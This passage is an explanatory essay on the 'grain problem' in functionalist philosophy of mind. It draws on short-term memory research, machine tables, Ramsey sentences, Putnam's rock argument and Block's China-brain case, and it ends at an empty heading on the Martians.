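# The grain problem: how closely must a mechanism match a mental faculty to share its functional role?

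## Functionalism and the choice of grain

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that something is a pain or a belief because of what it does, whatever it consists of. Each type of mental state has a functional role, which is the pattern of causes and effects that links it to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Many ordinary concepts are also defined by function. Ned Block (1996) gives the example of a carburettor in *What is Functionalism?*. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, regardless of what metal it contains.

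The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) applies the idea to pain, in a deliberately simple version. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Suppose that in humans the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres does all of this. A realiser is the physical state or mechanism that plays the role in a given system, so C-fibre firing would be the realiser of human pain. A silicon-based Martian might have a quite different state with the same causes and effects, and on this theory the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where relevantly different physical mechanisms play one functional role.

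Pain is a single mental state, as is remembering that the shop shuts at six. A faculty is a mental capacity, such as attention or the ability to remember things. Functionalists treat both the same way. In an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a psychologist explains forgetting by supposing that memory traces decay, and any brain process that does what the theory requires of decay counts as decay, whatever its chemistry.

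None of this settles how much of a role two systems must have in common before they share it. Must the Martian wince? Must it have beliefs about its body, or would it be enough to pull away from whatever is injuring it? These are questions about grain, the amount of detail in a description. A finer grain draws distinctions that a coarser one ignores, as "diesel van" does compared with "vehicle". Redescribing something with less detail, by treating different states as the same, is coarse-graining: a nurse who writes down only "fever" or "no fever" has coarse-grained a patient's temperature. (Wilfrid Sellars's "grain problem", about how smooth and continuous experience could belong to a brain composed of separate particles, is a different problem with the same name.)

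Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* is the source of the usual names for the two ways to get the grain wrong, liberalism and chauvinism. Liberalism ascribes mental properties to things that lack them. Block imagines a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recording of the word "ouch". Damage to the skin puts the machine into a state that plays the recording and causes a second state, which wrinkles the brow. If pain were defined only as a state that is caused by skin damage and causes "ouch" and a wrinkled brow, the machine would be in pain. Chauvinism denies mental properties to things that have them. Someone who held that pain is a state of the human brain would have to deny that a Martian could feel pain, however closely its inner life matched ours.

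### Short-term memory at three grains

Human short-term memory illustrates the choice of grain well, because psychologists have studied it in great detail and a functional description can include almost any amount of that detail.

Described coarsely, short-term memory takes items in and gives them back later. A shopping list and a cloakroom both fit this description. Someone writes "eggs" and "milk" on the list at home and reads them off in the shop.

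A middle description adds that short-term memory holds only a few items, loses them as new ones arrive, and supplies material for reasoning. The shopping list no longer fits. A long enough sheet of paper holds a hundred items, adding "butter" does not erase "eggs", and the list takes no part in anyone's reasoning until someone reads it. (Whether a notebook could still count as part of its owner's memory is a separate dispute.) People do seem to fit the description. Half a century ago, Graham Hitch and Alan Baddeley filled volunteers' short-term memory with irrelevant material and then asked them to reason, understand prose or learn lists. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that a full load interfered moderately with all three activities, and a light load interfered little or not at all. So reasoning does draw on short-term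 memory, though evidently not on that alone.

The fine description names a mechanism in which short-term memory holds speech sounds that fade within about two seconds unless the person silently repeats them. The two-second figure comes from Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975). *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory* reported that people remember fewer words when the words are long. Given five country names to repeat in order, subjects placed an average of 4.17 correctly when the names were short, like Chad and Malta, and 2.80 when they were long, like Czechoslovakia and Nicaragua. Across materials, the number of words a person could remember was close to the number that the same person could read aloud in about two seconds. The fading time is inferred from this limit and was not observed directly. If people retain a list by repeating it, and can retain only as much as they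 can say in two seconds, then each word presumably lasts about that long between repetitions.

The fine description also explains why only a limited number of words can be held in memory, whereas the middle one just includes the limit. Each extra word lengthens the rehearsal cycle, so some words fade before they are rehearsed again.

### Where deaf signers fit

Deaf people who use a sign language have short-term memory, but many of them do not keep a list in mind by repeating speech sounds. Taken literally, the fine-grained description would imply that these people have no short-term memory.

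Deaf signers seem to rehearse signs in much the same way that hearing people rehearse words. Wilson and Emmorey (1998), in *A "word length effect" for sign language*, showed lists of five signs to 12 deaf students whose main language was American Sign Language. Some lists used signs that travel a long way, such as "piano". Others used signs that stay in one place, such as "typewriter", which has the same handshape. After each list, the students saw one of its signs again and had to produce the sign that had come next. They did better with the signs that stay in one place. This advantage disappeared when they had to keep their hands circling one another throughout the task, just as the advantage of short words disappears when a hearing person keeps repeating an irrelevant syllable. The natural explanation is that signers rehearse with their hands, or with whatever part of the brain plans hand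 movements.

This was a small experiment, and the length effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, so on its own it would be weak evidence. But Wilson and Emmorey had already found that signers have more trouble with lists of signs that share a handshape, much as speakers do with words that sound alike. A later review, *Professional or Amateur?*, lists four such effects that researchers have found in both speech and sign.

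The fine description is easy to repair. Replacing "speech sounds" with something like "words or signs, in the form in which the person would produce them" makes it fit signers again. It still excludes the shopping list, because ink does not fade in two seconds and nobody refreshes it by rehearsal.

The match between sign and speech is close but not exact, which raises the question of how much further the repair should go. Hearing children do much worse at repeating digits backwards than forwards, whereas Wilson and Emmorey report that deaf children who had signed from birth did about equally well in both directions. Signers also tend to recall shorter lists in order than speakers do. Earlier work summarised in *Similar digit-based working memory in deaf signers and hearing non-signers* found this gap when people only had to hold items in mind, but not when they also had to work on them at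 the same time. Studies reviewed by Hall and Bavelier (2011) in *Short-term memory stages in sign vs. speech* found that the gap remains even for items that take equally long to say and to sign. This suggests that the gap does not arise just because signs take longer to produce, so that fewer of them fit into two seconds.

Hall and Bavelier's own experiment is a problem for the view that such differences are part of the functional role. They analysed results from 61 hearing people who knew both English and American Sign Language. Each person watched sequences of digits in one of the languages, copied them along the way by signing or silently mouthing, and then recalled them in sign or speech, in every combination. Watching in sign and copying in sign each lowered the number of digits recalled, while recalling in sign slightly raised it. Deafness cannot be the cause, because everyone could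 hear and the experiment compared each person's own scores across conditions. If the exact number of digits recalled were part of the role, a bilingual person would have one short-term memory when she mouthed the digits and another when she signed them. That seems an absurd way to count faculties, but it might be a sensible way to count codes or strategies, which suggests that the right grain depends partly on what one is counting.

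Hearing people who know no sign language can also fail to fit the fine description. When Baddeley and his colleagues first presented their words in writing, at a slow pace, short words no longer had a reliable advantage. A couple of the eight subjects did substantially better on the long words. The experimenters asked a further group how they had remembered the list, and those who did better on long words said they had used mental images. The experimenters therefore instructed the next set of subjects to rehearse. This is reasonable if the aim is to study rehearsal, but people who remember words by picturing them are still using short-term memory.

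### Three places where grain can vary

A functional role has several parts, and one can describe each in more or less detail independently of the rest. Grain therefore varies along several scales, not just one from coarse to fine, as the discussion so far has suggested.

The fine description excluded signers because it required sounds as inputs and outputs. Block's *What is Functionalism?* describes more exotic creatures, some with limbs that end in wheels, and others made of gas that can sense and handle gases but cannot tell one solid or liquid from another. A theory that specifies behaviour by the movements of arms and legs will exclude them, however they think. We could avoid mentioning bodies by describing inputs and outputs purely by their relations to everything else, but Block objects that the resulting pattern is so abstract that the economy of Bolivia might fit it, if a wealthy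 eccentric manipulated it in the right way. We must also choose whether the input to memory is the word "milk" on a page or a pattern of activity in particular sensory receptors. If it is the pattern of activity, only creatures with nerves like ours could share the faculty.

Mechanisms can also differ in their internal states, the steps between input and output. One memory might have a fixed number of slots, with each new item displacing an old one. In another, every item might fade with time and be restored by rehearsal. Both lose items when the list gets too long, so they are the same at the middle grain. They differ at a finer grain, and an experiment can tell them apart. If each slot holds one word, syllable or speech sound, recall should not depend on how long the words take to say. Baddeley and colleagues therefore compared words with the same number of syllables and speech sounds but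 different spoken durations, such as "pectin" and "harpoon". Subjects recalled 72.2% of the quick words and 61.6% of the slow ones, which was evidence for fading.

Other researchers failed to reproduce the effect of duration when the number of syllables stayed the same, and Hitch and colleagues now regard it as unresolved whether memories in the store fade with time at all. They still describe it as a speech-based store of limited capacity that loses information rapidly and that rehearsal can refresh, but they leave open how the loss happens. They have therefore adopted a coarser grain where the evidence became doubtful. This seems wise, because if fading within two seconds were part of the definition of short-term memory, and the critics of fading turned out to be right, nobody, hearing or deaf, would ever have had a short-term memory.

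The remaining choice is which other states the faculty must connect to. The middle description requires a link to reasoning, but one could require more. Hitch and colleagues describe evidence that the speech-based store is crucial for learning new vocabulary, and that knowledge already in long-term memory helps people recall far more words when the words form a sentence. These links may be part of what short-term memory is, or they may just happen to exist in people who talk. If learning words is part of the role, then no animal without language has short-term memory, which looks like chauvinism again.

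This difficulty is general, because every mental state connects to others, which connect to others in turn. Block illustrates it with two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". In some circumstances that difference matters mentally, so a complete theory of each person has to include it. But then their pains have different effects, and so do all the states connected to their pains, so the two share almost no mental states. Some functionalists reply that a creature shares our states if it approximately fits the theory, or if it fits the part of the theory that defines the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not easy to specify what counts as approximate, or which part defines the state. Other functionalists accept a fine grain, and think it right that only psychologically similar creatures should share our mental states. That position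 is at least consistent for a whole psychology, but it is harder to accept for a single faculty, as the bilinguals show.

### Having a mind and having a faculty

Whether a system shares one of our faculties is a separate question from whether it has a mind, since a system could share the faculty without having a mind or have a mind without sharing the faculty.

A well-known patient, studied by the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington, could repeat back only very short lists of spoken words, yet had no obvious general deficit in thinking. The question was whether one mechanism in the patient's mind still did its usual job, since nobody doubted that the patient had a mind. Hitch and colleagues favour the explanation that the speech-based store was damaged while the processes that control attention were intact.

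The reverse case comes from computer simulation. Hitch and colleagues describe a program, written to model the speech-based store, that reproduced the effects of word length, similar-sounding words and irrelevant articulation, and also made errors of order. Its internal states match the human mechanism at quite a fine grain. Yet such models have nothing corresponding to the control of attention, and they need extra assumptions to capture how people use the store in reasoning or mental arithmetic. So the program closely fits a detailed description of the mechanism but doesn't fit the middle description, which requires a link to reasoning. Adding that link would strengthen the claim that the program shares the faculty, but whether it had a mind would remain a separate question.

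An account can be too liberal or too chauvinist both about which systems have mental states and about which mechanisms play the role of a particular faculty. Block's argument that functionalism is either too liberal or too chauvinist is mainly about the first question, where the grain has to separate things with minds from things without them. When the question is whether a mechanism plays the role of short-term memory, the grain only has to separate short-term memory from other ways of storing information, including long-term memory in the same mind and writing on paper.

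## How a functional role is written down

Ordinary English is often too loose to settle whether two systems have the same role. "Holds only a few items" could mean four or nine, and it leaves open what happens when an item arrives beyond that limit. Functionalists have therefore used two notations that are more exact than English, the machine table from the theory of computing and the Ramsey sentence from logic.

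### Machine tables

A machine table lists a machine's output and next state for each combination of current state and input. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two states, S1 and S2.

| | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | No output; go to S2 | Release a Coke; go to S1 |
| A dime goes in | Release a Coke; stay in S1 | Release a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

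Suppose the machine starts in S1 and a customer inserts a nickel. That is too little for a Coke, so nothing comes out, but the machine moves to S2, where a second nickel is enough. If her second coin is a dime, she has paid fifteen cents and gets a Coke and a nickel in change.

The table defines S2 only by what comes out, and which state follows, when each coin goes in. It does not describe S2 as "five cents of credit", though that is a natural way to think of it. S2 might be a raised lever or a charged capacitor, and Block adds that it need not even be physical, as long as it has these connections. The table does specify the inputs and outputs themselves, so a machine that took pesos would not fit it.

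A table like this, with a finite number of states, completely describes a kind of machine called a finite automaton. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that any creature with a mind is an automaton with an enormous table, and that each of its mental states is one of the states in the table. His tables gave probabilities for each output and next state, because people are less predictable than drinks machines. Block suggests a crude picture of the proposal in which S1 is the desire for a dime and S2 is the desire for a nickel, though no functionalist believes that a drinks machine has desires.

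The proposal improved on behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Someone who believes it will rain may or may not take an umbrella, depending on whether she wants to stay dry, so no single disposition corresponds to the belief. A machine table can allow for this because the effect of an input depends on the current state, as when a nickel produces a Coke in S2 but not in S1.

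### Ramsey sentences

A Ramsey sentence starts from a theory that contains mental words. David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed in 1972 how to remove those words and keep the relations among the states. Take the toy theory that Block's machine with the artificial skin satisfied: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To form its Ramsey sentence, replace "pain" and "worry" with variables and claim that some pair of states fits:

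There are two states, F₁ and F₂, such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂, and F₂ causes a wrinkled brow.

In general, one can write a psychological theory as T(S₁ … Sₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ), where the S's are mental states, the I's are inputs and the O's are outputs. Its Ramsey sentence is

∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ)

where "∃" means "there is". Only the mental terms have given way to variables. To define pain, one adds that the creature is in the state whose variable replaced the word "pain":

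x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ [T(F₁, F₂; skin damage; "ouch", brow wrinkling) and x is in F₁]

Neither "pain" nor "worry" appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is not circular, even though being in pain depends partly on having a state that plays the role of worry.

Adding a clause to the theory makes the role finer. If we add that worry causes the creature to shield the damaged skin, the Ramsey sentence requires F₂ to cause both a wrinkled brow and shielding. Block's machine, which was in pain under the old definition, has nothing to shield itself with, so it is not in pain under the new one. Because the clauses are joined by "and", a new clause can exclude systems that fit before but cannot admit any that didn't.

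The new clause about worry changed what can be in pain because the definition of each state contains the whole theory. Someone who wants a coarse role for pain therefore has to keep the rest of the theory coarse too, or find a principled way to cut the theory down.

The drinks machine also has a Ramsey sentence, with one clause for each of the four entries: there are two states such that a nickel in the first produces nothing and leads to the second, and so on. But the notations differ in two ways that affect grain. A machine table needs an entry for every combination of state and input, while a theory can leave things out. Each table state is also a state of the entire machine, so the machine can be in only one at a time, but the toy theory allows a creature to be in pain and worried at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists now prefer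 Ramsey sentences.

Anyone writing a Ramsey definition must still choose which clauses belong in the theory and whether to take them from common sense or scientific psychology. The definition can capture no more than its theory does. Block therefore describes functionalism as the "bold hypothesis" that some theory leaves nothing out, so that pain is the state the definition picks out.

### How one difference spreads

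Block and Fodor (1972) argued in *What Psychological States are Not* that mental states cannot be machine-table states, partly because table states are too fine-grained. Their example was two people who stub their toes, one saying "damn" and the other "darn", but the reasoning is easier to follow with drinks machines.

A second machine could be just like the first except that it gives no change. Call its states Z1 and Z2. When it is in Z2 and a dime goes in, it releases a Coke but no nickel, so Z2 is a different state from S2. S1 and Z1 also differ, even though each coin produces the same output in both. A nickel takes one machine from S1 to S2 and the other from Z1 to Z2, and table states are the same only if they lead to the same states. The two machines therefore have no state in common.

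The result holds for any two machines in which every state can eventually lead to every other. If the machines shared one state, they would have to share every state it can eventually lead to, which is all of them. So they share all their states or none. If mental states were table states, the same could be true of the two people with stubbed toes.

We can remove this one difference by coarse-graining the outputs. We could enter both "damn" and "darn" as "mild oath", just as we could make the two drinks machines match by recording only whether a Coke comes out. But people differ in many other ways, and a machine table doesn't specify which differences to ignore. If we ignore enough of them, everything matches. Block and Fodor credit Putnam with the observation that if nothing counts as a change of state, every object fits a table with a single state.

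Several of Block and Fodor's other objections arise because a table state belongs to the machine as a whole. A person can feel hungry while thinking about a bus timetable, and what she does next may depend on both, but an automaton cannot be in two table states at once. We could instead describe her as several automata that run in parallel and exchange signals. We can convert any such set into one equivalent automaton, but Block and Fodor point out that the set and the single automaton cannot both be the best description of her.

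A table is also a finite list with no structure among its items. People seem able to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on, limited only by memory and lifespan. The belief that it is cold and wet seems to contain the belief that it is cold, whereas table state S2 does not contain S1. Beliefs also differ from table states in how they relate to time. A machine can be in any of its table states at a given moment, just as a person can be speaking French at a given moment, but believing that Paris is in France is not an activity that a person can be in the middle of.

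Block and Fodor also worried that two states might have all the same causes and effects and yet feel different, or that one might not feel like anything. That would count against any functional definition. Their other arguments leave room for mental states to be a more abstract feature of an automaton, such as a pattern across many table states. They suggest that the laws of psychology should decide which differences matter. Similarly, physicists classify elementary particles by charge and not by distance from the North Pole, because there are fundamental laws about charge.

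### A machine that looks up its answers

Machine tables can also be too coarse. A drinks machine could contain a printed book and keep a list of every coin it has received. When a coin goes in, the machine adds it to the list, finds the book's entry for that exact list, and produces the output printed there. The entry for "nickel" is no output. The entry for "nickel, nickel" is a Coke, and the entry for "nickel, dime" is a Coke and a nickel.

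There are two possible sequences of one coin, four of two coins, and 1,024 of ten coins. A book that covers every sequence of up to ten coins therefore needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. A book for up to twenty coins needs more than two million. For the first ten coins, no customer could tell this machine from the original, but nothing inside it corresponds to a lever that goes up when there are five cents of credit.

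We can write the lookup machine's own table by treating each list as a state. The machine might hold any of 1,023 lists when a coin arrives, from the empty list up to the 512 lists of nine coins. Each list needs one entry for a nickel and one for a dime, which gives the same 2,046 entries.

Two lists can now be merged if the machine would respond the same way after either one to any further coins the book covers. "Dime" and "nickel, nickel" merge, because after either one a nickel gets nothing and a dime gets a Coke. Which lists merge depends only on whether the number of nickels since the last dime, or since the start if there has been no dime, is even or odd. It is even for 682 of the lists, which merge into one state, and odd for the other 341, which merge into another. A nickel in the even state produces nothing and takes the machine to the odd state. A nickel in the odd state produces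 a Coke and takes the machine back. A dime in the even state produces a Coke and leaves the machine there. A dime in the odd state produces a Coke and a nickel and takes the machine to the even state. These are the four entries for S1 and S2, so merging has turned the 2,046-entry table into the two-state table.

The match lasts only ten coins, after which the book runs out. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) notes that whether a lookup table for a whole person fits that person's table depends on whether we excuse its failures at the end of the book. He adds that human beings may fail to fit the table for the same reason, since their lifetimes are also finite.

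A more detailed table would not exclude the lookup machine. Suppose an engineer describes the original machine with three states, to distinguish "no credit, last coin a dime" from "no credit, last coin a nickel". The lookup machine fits this table too. Its list contains everything that has happened so far, so we can work out from each possible list which of the three states the original machine would be in, and label the list with that state. Chalmers proves more generally that any system that records all its inputs fits every finite table with the right inputs and outputs, provided it also has a spare dial whose settings can stand for states that the automaton would never reach from its starting point. So a table of whole-system states does not distinguish a lookup device from a structured mechanism that behaves in the same way.

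His illustration is a pair of machines that take in numbers. One prints zero whatever the number is, and the other works out whether the number is prime, then prints zero regardless. If the first machine is given a record of its inputs and a dial, it fits the table of the second. If mental states were table states, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, as long as both carried a video camera and a dial. That view is very close to behaviourism, which functionalism was supposed to replace.

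### States with parts

Chalmers's remedy is to describe the parts of a system separately. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values [S¹, S², … Sⁿ], one for each part. Each part has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of the parts and the current input. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require. This must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

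Suppose the price of a Coke rises to twenty cents, and a new machine keeps track of credit with two switches, one for five cents and one for ten. The rules are as follows:

- A nickel flips the five-cent switch, and a dime does not affect it.
- A dime flips the ten-cent switch. A nickel flips it too, but only if the five-cent switch was on.
- A Coke comes out whenever the ten-cent switch goes from on to off.

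With fifteen cents of credit, both switches are on. A nickel then turns both off and releases a Coke. A dime also releases a Coke, but it turns off only the ten-cent switch, which leaves five cents of credit for the next customer.

Another machine does the same job with a wheel that has four positions. A nickel turns the wheel by one position and a dime by two, and a Coke comes out whenever the wheel reaches or passes its starting point. Both machines fit the same table, which has four states and eight entries, but only the machine with switches fits the combinatorial description. If a mechanic turned on its five-cent switch, the ten-cent switch would stay as it was, and the next nickel would flip both. The wheel has no separate region for the five-cent value that a mechanic could adjust this way.

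A lookup machine fails for the same reason. The setting that the five-cent switch would have depends on the entire list, because it depends on whether the total number of nickels is odd. The ten-cent switch's setting also depends on the entire list, so the two values are not held in separate parts of it.

So the combinatorial description is finer than the table, and it adds the right kind of detail if we care about how a system produces its behaviour. It also resolves some of the worries about whole-system states, since several parts can have their own values at the same time. Psychologists already describe short-term memory in much this way, with a store, a process that refreshes it, and a separate component that controls attention.

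### Putnam's rock

Putnam later rejected his own proposal. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. If he is right, and implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds.

Putnam began with an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. A rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be described as going through the same states. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering the rock slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. If "A" means any of the physical conditions that the rock was in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" means any of those from the second, fourth and sixth, then the rock went through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton would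 have done. Different labels would make the rock match a different automaton.

This coarse-graining is unrestricted, since Putnam could count any of the rock's conditions as the same state once he knew what the rock had done. Some philosophers object that states grouped this way are unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he bases his own reply to Putnam on what the rock would have done in other circumstances.

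A machine table covers what would happen as well as what does happen. A dime must be able to release a Coke even on a day when nobody buys one. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition with no label. And if the automaton also has states C and D, with C leading to D, but enters neither on this run, nothing about the rock ensures that it would have gone from C to D.

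Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably runs through a fixed series of states, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and other settings of the dial provide labels for the states that the automaton missed, such as C and D. A rock with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Clocks and dials are common, and even a mark on the rock's surface could serve as the dial. Chalmers responds that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can be followed by only one other. Once we require inputs and outputs, most rocks no longer qualify, because they do not behave in the right way. But any system that does behave in the right way, and that keeps a record of its inputs, still counts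 as having every internal organisation that would produce that behaviour.

Combinatorial-state automata block this last step. Suppose each of two regions keeps its own list of the coins so far, in order to imitate the machine with two switches. As long as nobody interferes, each list determines the correct setting for its switch. But if a mechanic changes the five-cent region, the next nickel should affect the ten-cent region differently, and the ten-cent region's list doesn't record the change.

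To get round this, every region would have to copy the contents of all the regions at every step. A system with three regions would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. An imitation of a brain, which has far more than three parts, would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain time. So no rock implements an automaton with the complexity of a mind just because someone has labelled it cleverly.

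### What critics still dispute

The simple mapping account, which Putnam exploited, holds that a system implements an automaton whenever its changes of state mirror the automaton's. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the account has obvious attractions, such as covering many kinds of computational model, but that most philosophers regard it as untenable. Philosophers agree much less on what to add to it.

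Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton running a program. Chalmers need not deny this, because he holds that going through the right series on one occasion is not enough. The dispute is then about whether what a system would have done, but didn't, can affect which mental states it has.

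Whether a system remembers something can surely depend on table entries it is not using, since these describe what it would do in other circumstances. A recording of someone reciting a shopping list produces the right words in the right order, but it would have produced the same words whatever was on the list, so it does not remember anything. Conscious experience is a harder case. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection that is not in use could change what someone is experiencing. If it could not, it is hard to see why experience should depend on unused table entries.

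Another dispute is about systems that fit several descriptions. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, points out that one physical system may implement several automata at once, including ones that would correspond to different minds. In his view, this undermines the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Chalmers had accepted that one lump of matter might support two minds, as a computer can run two programs, and proposed that a mind belongs to a system together with a particular automaton. It is less strange for one system to have several faculties than several minds, since one brain has both memory and attention.

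In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir gives another explanation of why rocks do not compute. He argues that computing systems such as laptops and nervous systems must have semantic properties, meaning roughly that their states are about something, and that rocks have none. If he is right, the values and rules in a combinatorial description do not fully specify a computation, because they leave out what the states represent.

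The system that copies everything at each step is logically possible, though impossible in practice, and it would count as a genuine implementation under Chalmers's definition. He thinks it should not. He suggests requiring that a single uniform mechanism underlie each rule, but does not work out what "uniform" would mean.

The other problem is that requiring distinct regions may be too strict. Computers often move a stored value from one place in memory to another and keep track of it with a pointer, so no fixed region holds it. But if we dropped the requirement entirely, the wheel would pass for the machine with switches. If we number the wheel's positions 0 to 3, we could say that the five-cent switch is "on" at 1 or 3 and the ten-cent switch is "on" at 2 or 3. Every rule would then hold, although the wheel has no switches. The account needs a test for when two parts are independent that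 is looser than "in different places" and stricter than "describable separately". This matters for brains too, where the same cells may well contribute to several functions.

Even with a perfect account of independence, someone would have to decide how many parts a description should include. Chalmers holds that whether a system fits a given description is objective, but that a brain fits many descriptions, at different levels of detail, and that our purposes may determine which one we use. A description of short-term memory with one part for the store and another for rehearsal could fit both a signer and a speaker, but one with a part for every neuron would probably fit only one person. The problem with "damn" and "darn" would then return.

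## Block's argument that functionalism is either too liberal or too chauvinist

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues that nobody has found a way to specify mental states that avoids both liberalism and chauvinism, and he doubts that anyone will.

1. A functionalist takes the roles of mental states either from common sense or from scientific psychology.
2. Common-sense roles fit some things that have no mind, so they are too liberal.
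3. Roles taken from human psychology do not fit some creatures that do have minds, so they are too chauvinist.
4. A psychology of all creatures with minds might avoid both errors, but nobody knows whether such a psychology is possible.
5. Any version must also describe inputs and outputs, and every known way of describing them is too liberal or too chauvinist.

A common-sense functionalist can specify the roles of mental states using only what everybody knows, such as that injuries hurt and that people forget things. A Psychofunctionalist holds that scientific psychology specifies the roles, and so can use whatever psychologists discover, including processes that nobody is aware of. The coarse description of short-term memory is common sense, but the fine one, which includes fading speech sounds, comes from laboratory research, so only a Psychofunctionalist could make it part of the role.

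### The little men

Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there work the nerves that lead to the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter. The head is full of little men, each responsible for one entry in a machine table that describes you. When the card shows G and light 17 comes on, for example, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. He doesn't need to know what the button does. Together, the men make the body behave as you would, and as the letter on the card changes, the system goes through the states in your table.

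Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who use two-way radios and see the letter on satellites. They run the body for an hour, but a system can fit the table even if it exists only for an instant, because the table covers what the system would do in any of its states, given any input. That includes how you would react to a week of reading nothing but *Reader's Digest*, even if the week never happens. The nation would also be very slow, but Block sees no reason why that should matter, since we might one day meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could talk to them only with the help of time-lapse photography.

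Speaks (2018), in *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia*, explains that if you have an itch during that hour, and an itch is a functional state, then the nation has an itch too. Block doubts that the nation has any mental states, and especially doubts that it has qualia, the philosophers' word for how such states feel, like the itchiness of an itch or the look of red.

Block admits that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, and that a lump of grey tissue also seems an unlikely thing to have feelings. But each of us knows from our own case that brains can produce feelings, and we don't know this about little men. We can also explain the robot's winces without mentioning pain, because someone designed it to wince whenever you would. The only remaining reason to think that the robot has a mind is functionalism itself, so we need to know whether there are good arguments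 for functionalism.

Block finds no support for the common-sense version of functionalism. Its defenders say that everybody knows the platitudes connecting pain with injury, worry and so on, and that these platitudes define pain. Block replies that someone could define pain as the cause of worry without accepting the functionalist definition, which replaces "worry" with a variable and so defines pain only as the cause of some state or other. Some sensations also have few platitudes about them. Wine drinkers immediately recognise the taste of tannin, but few people know its causes or effects. If people knew this little about two sensations, the two would have the same common-sense role, and a common-sense functionalist would have to count them as one even if they felt quite different.

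### Could the little men make up a mind?

Some functionalists, including Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, think that the nation and its robot body would have beliefs and desires. They think our intuition misleads us because the system is so much bigger than we are. An intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects sending simple signals back and forth, and might conclude that there was no intelligence there.

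This is the right kind of reply, because Block concedes that his argument would fail if someone could explain why the conclusion seems absurd when it isn't. But size cannot be the whole explanation, since the first robot is no bigger than a person and seems just as mindless.

A better reply appeals to the grain of the description. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give each citizen the job of one neuron, whereas each of Block's little men handles one entry in a table of whole-system states. Such a table can describe a lookup device as well as a structured mechanism. The robot's state is marked by one letter on a card, and nothing in the robot's head corresponds to a memory store that keeps its contents while attention moves elsewhere. A functionalist who requires separate parts, as Chalmers does, can therefore deny that the robot shares your organisation. Even common sense seems to require some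 separate parts, since everybody knows that a person can be in two mental states at once.

A nation with one citizen per neuron would have enough parts to fit the finer description, but Block remarks in a footnote that intuition "seems to founder" on that case. The system that does seem clearly mindless fits only the coarser description.

A billion people would also be far too few to implement a person's machine table. The drinks machine with two switches needed eight entries. A machine with 29 switches and still only two possible inputs would need 2²⁹ × 2 entries, or about 1.07 billion. Block can reply that the case only needs to be possible in principle.

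Putnam had tried to exclude such systems by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that each have the organisation needed for pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block points out that the robot's mechanical body lacks this organisation, so the rule does not exclude the robot. A rule against any sentient part would exclude pregnant women, so it would have to cover only sentient parts that are crucial to the organisation of the whole. Block has a counterexample to that too. Suppose that tiny people fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and make them behave exactly like ordinary matter. You eat food grown from this matter until it makes up most of your body. Your synapses work exactly as before, so you would presumably still feel pain, although thinking beings now control most of the matter in your body.

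William Lycan's version of functionalism requires more than the right causes and effects. *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) explains that Lycan takes the function of a mental capacity to be its purpose, which natural selection has established. Natural selection did not shape the people of China to produce someone else's itch, so they would not be playing the role of an itch.

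Requiring purposes to come from natural selection would also exclude computers. In the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), Lycan imagines Harry, a computer with limbs whose internal organisation is very like ours, and calls someone a "chauvinist" if they grant that Harry thinks but deny that he feels. If a designer can also supply purposes, Harry meets the requirement. But then so does the robot, because someone trained each little man to do his job. The requirement therefore excludes accidental matches, such as Putnam's rock, more effectively than deliberate imitations.

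### The Martians

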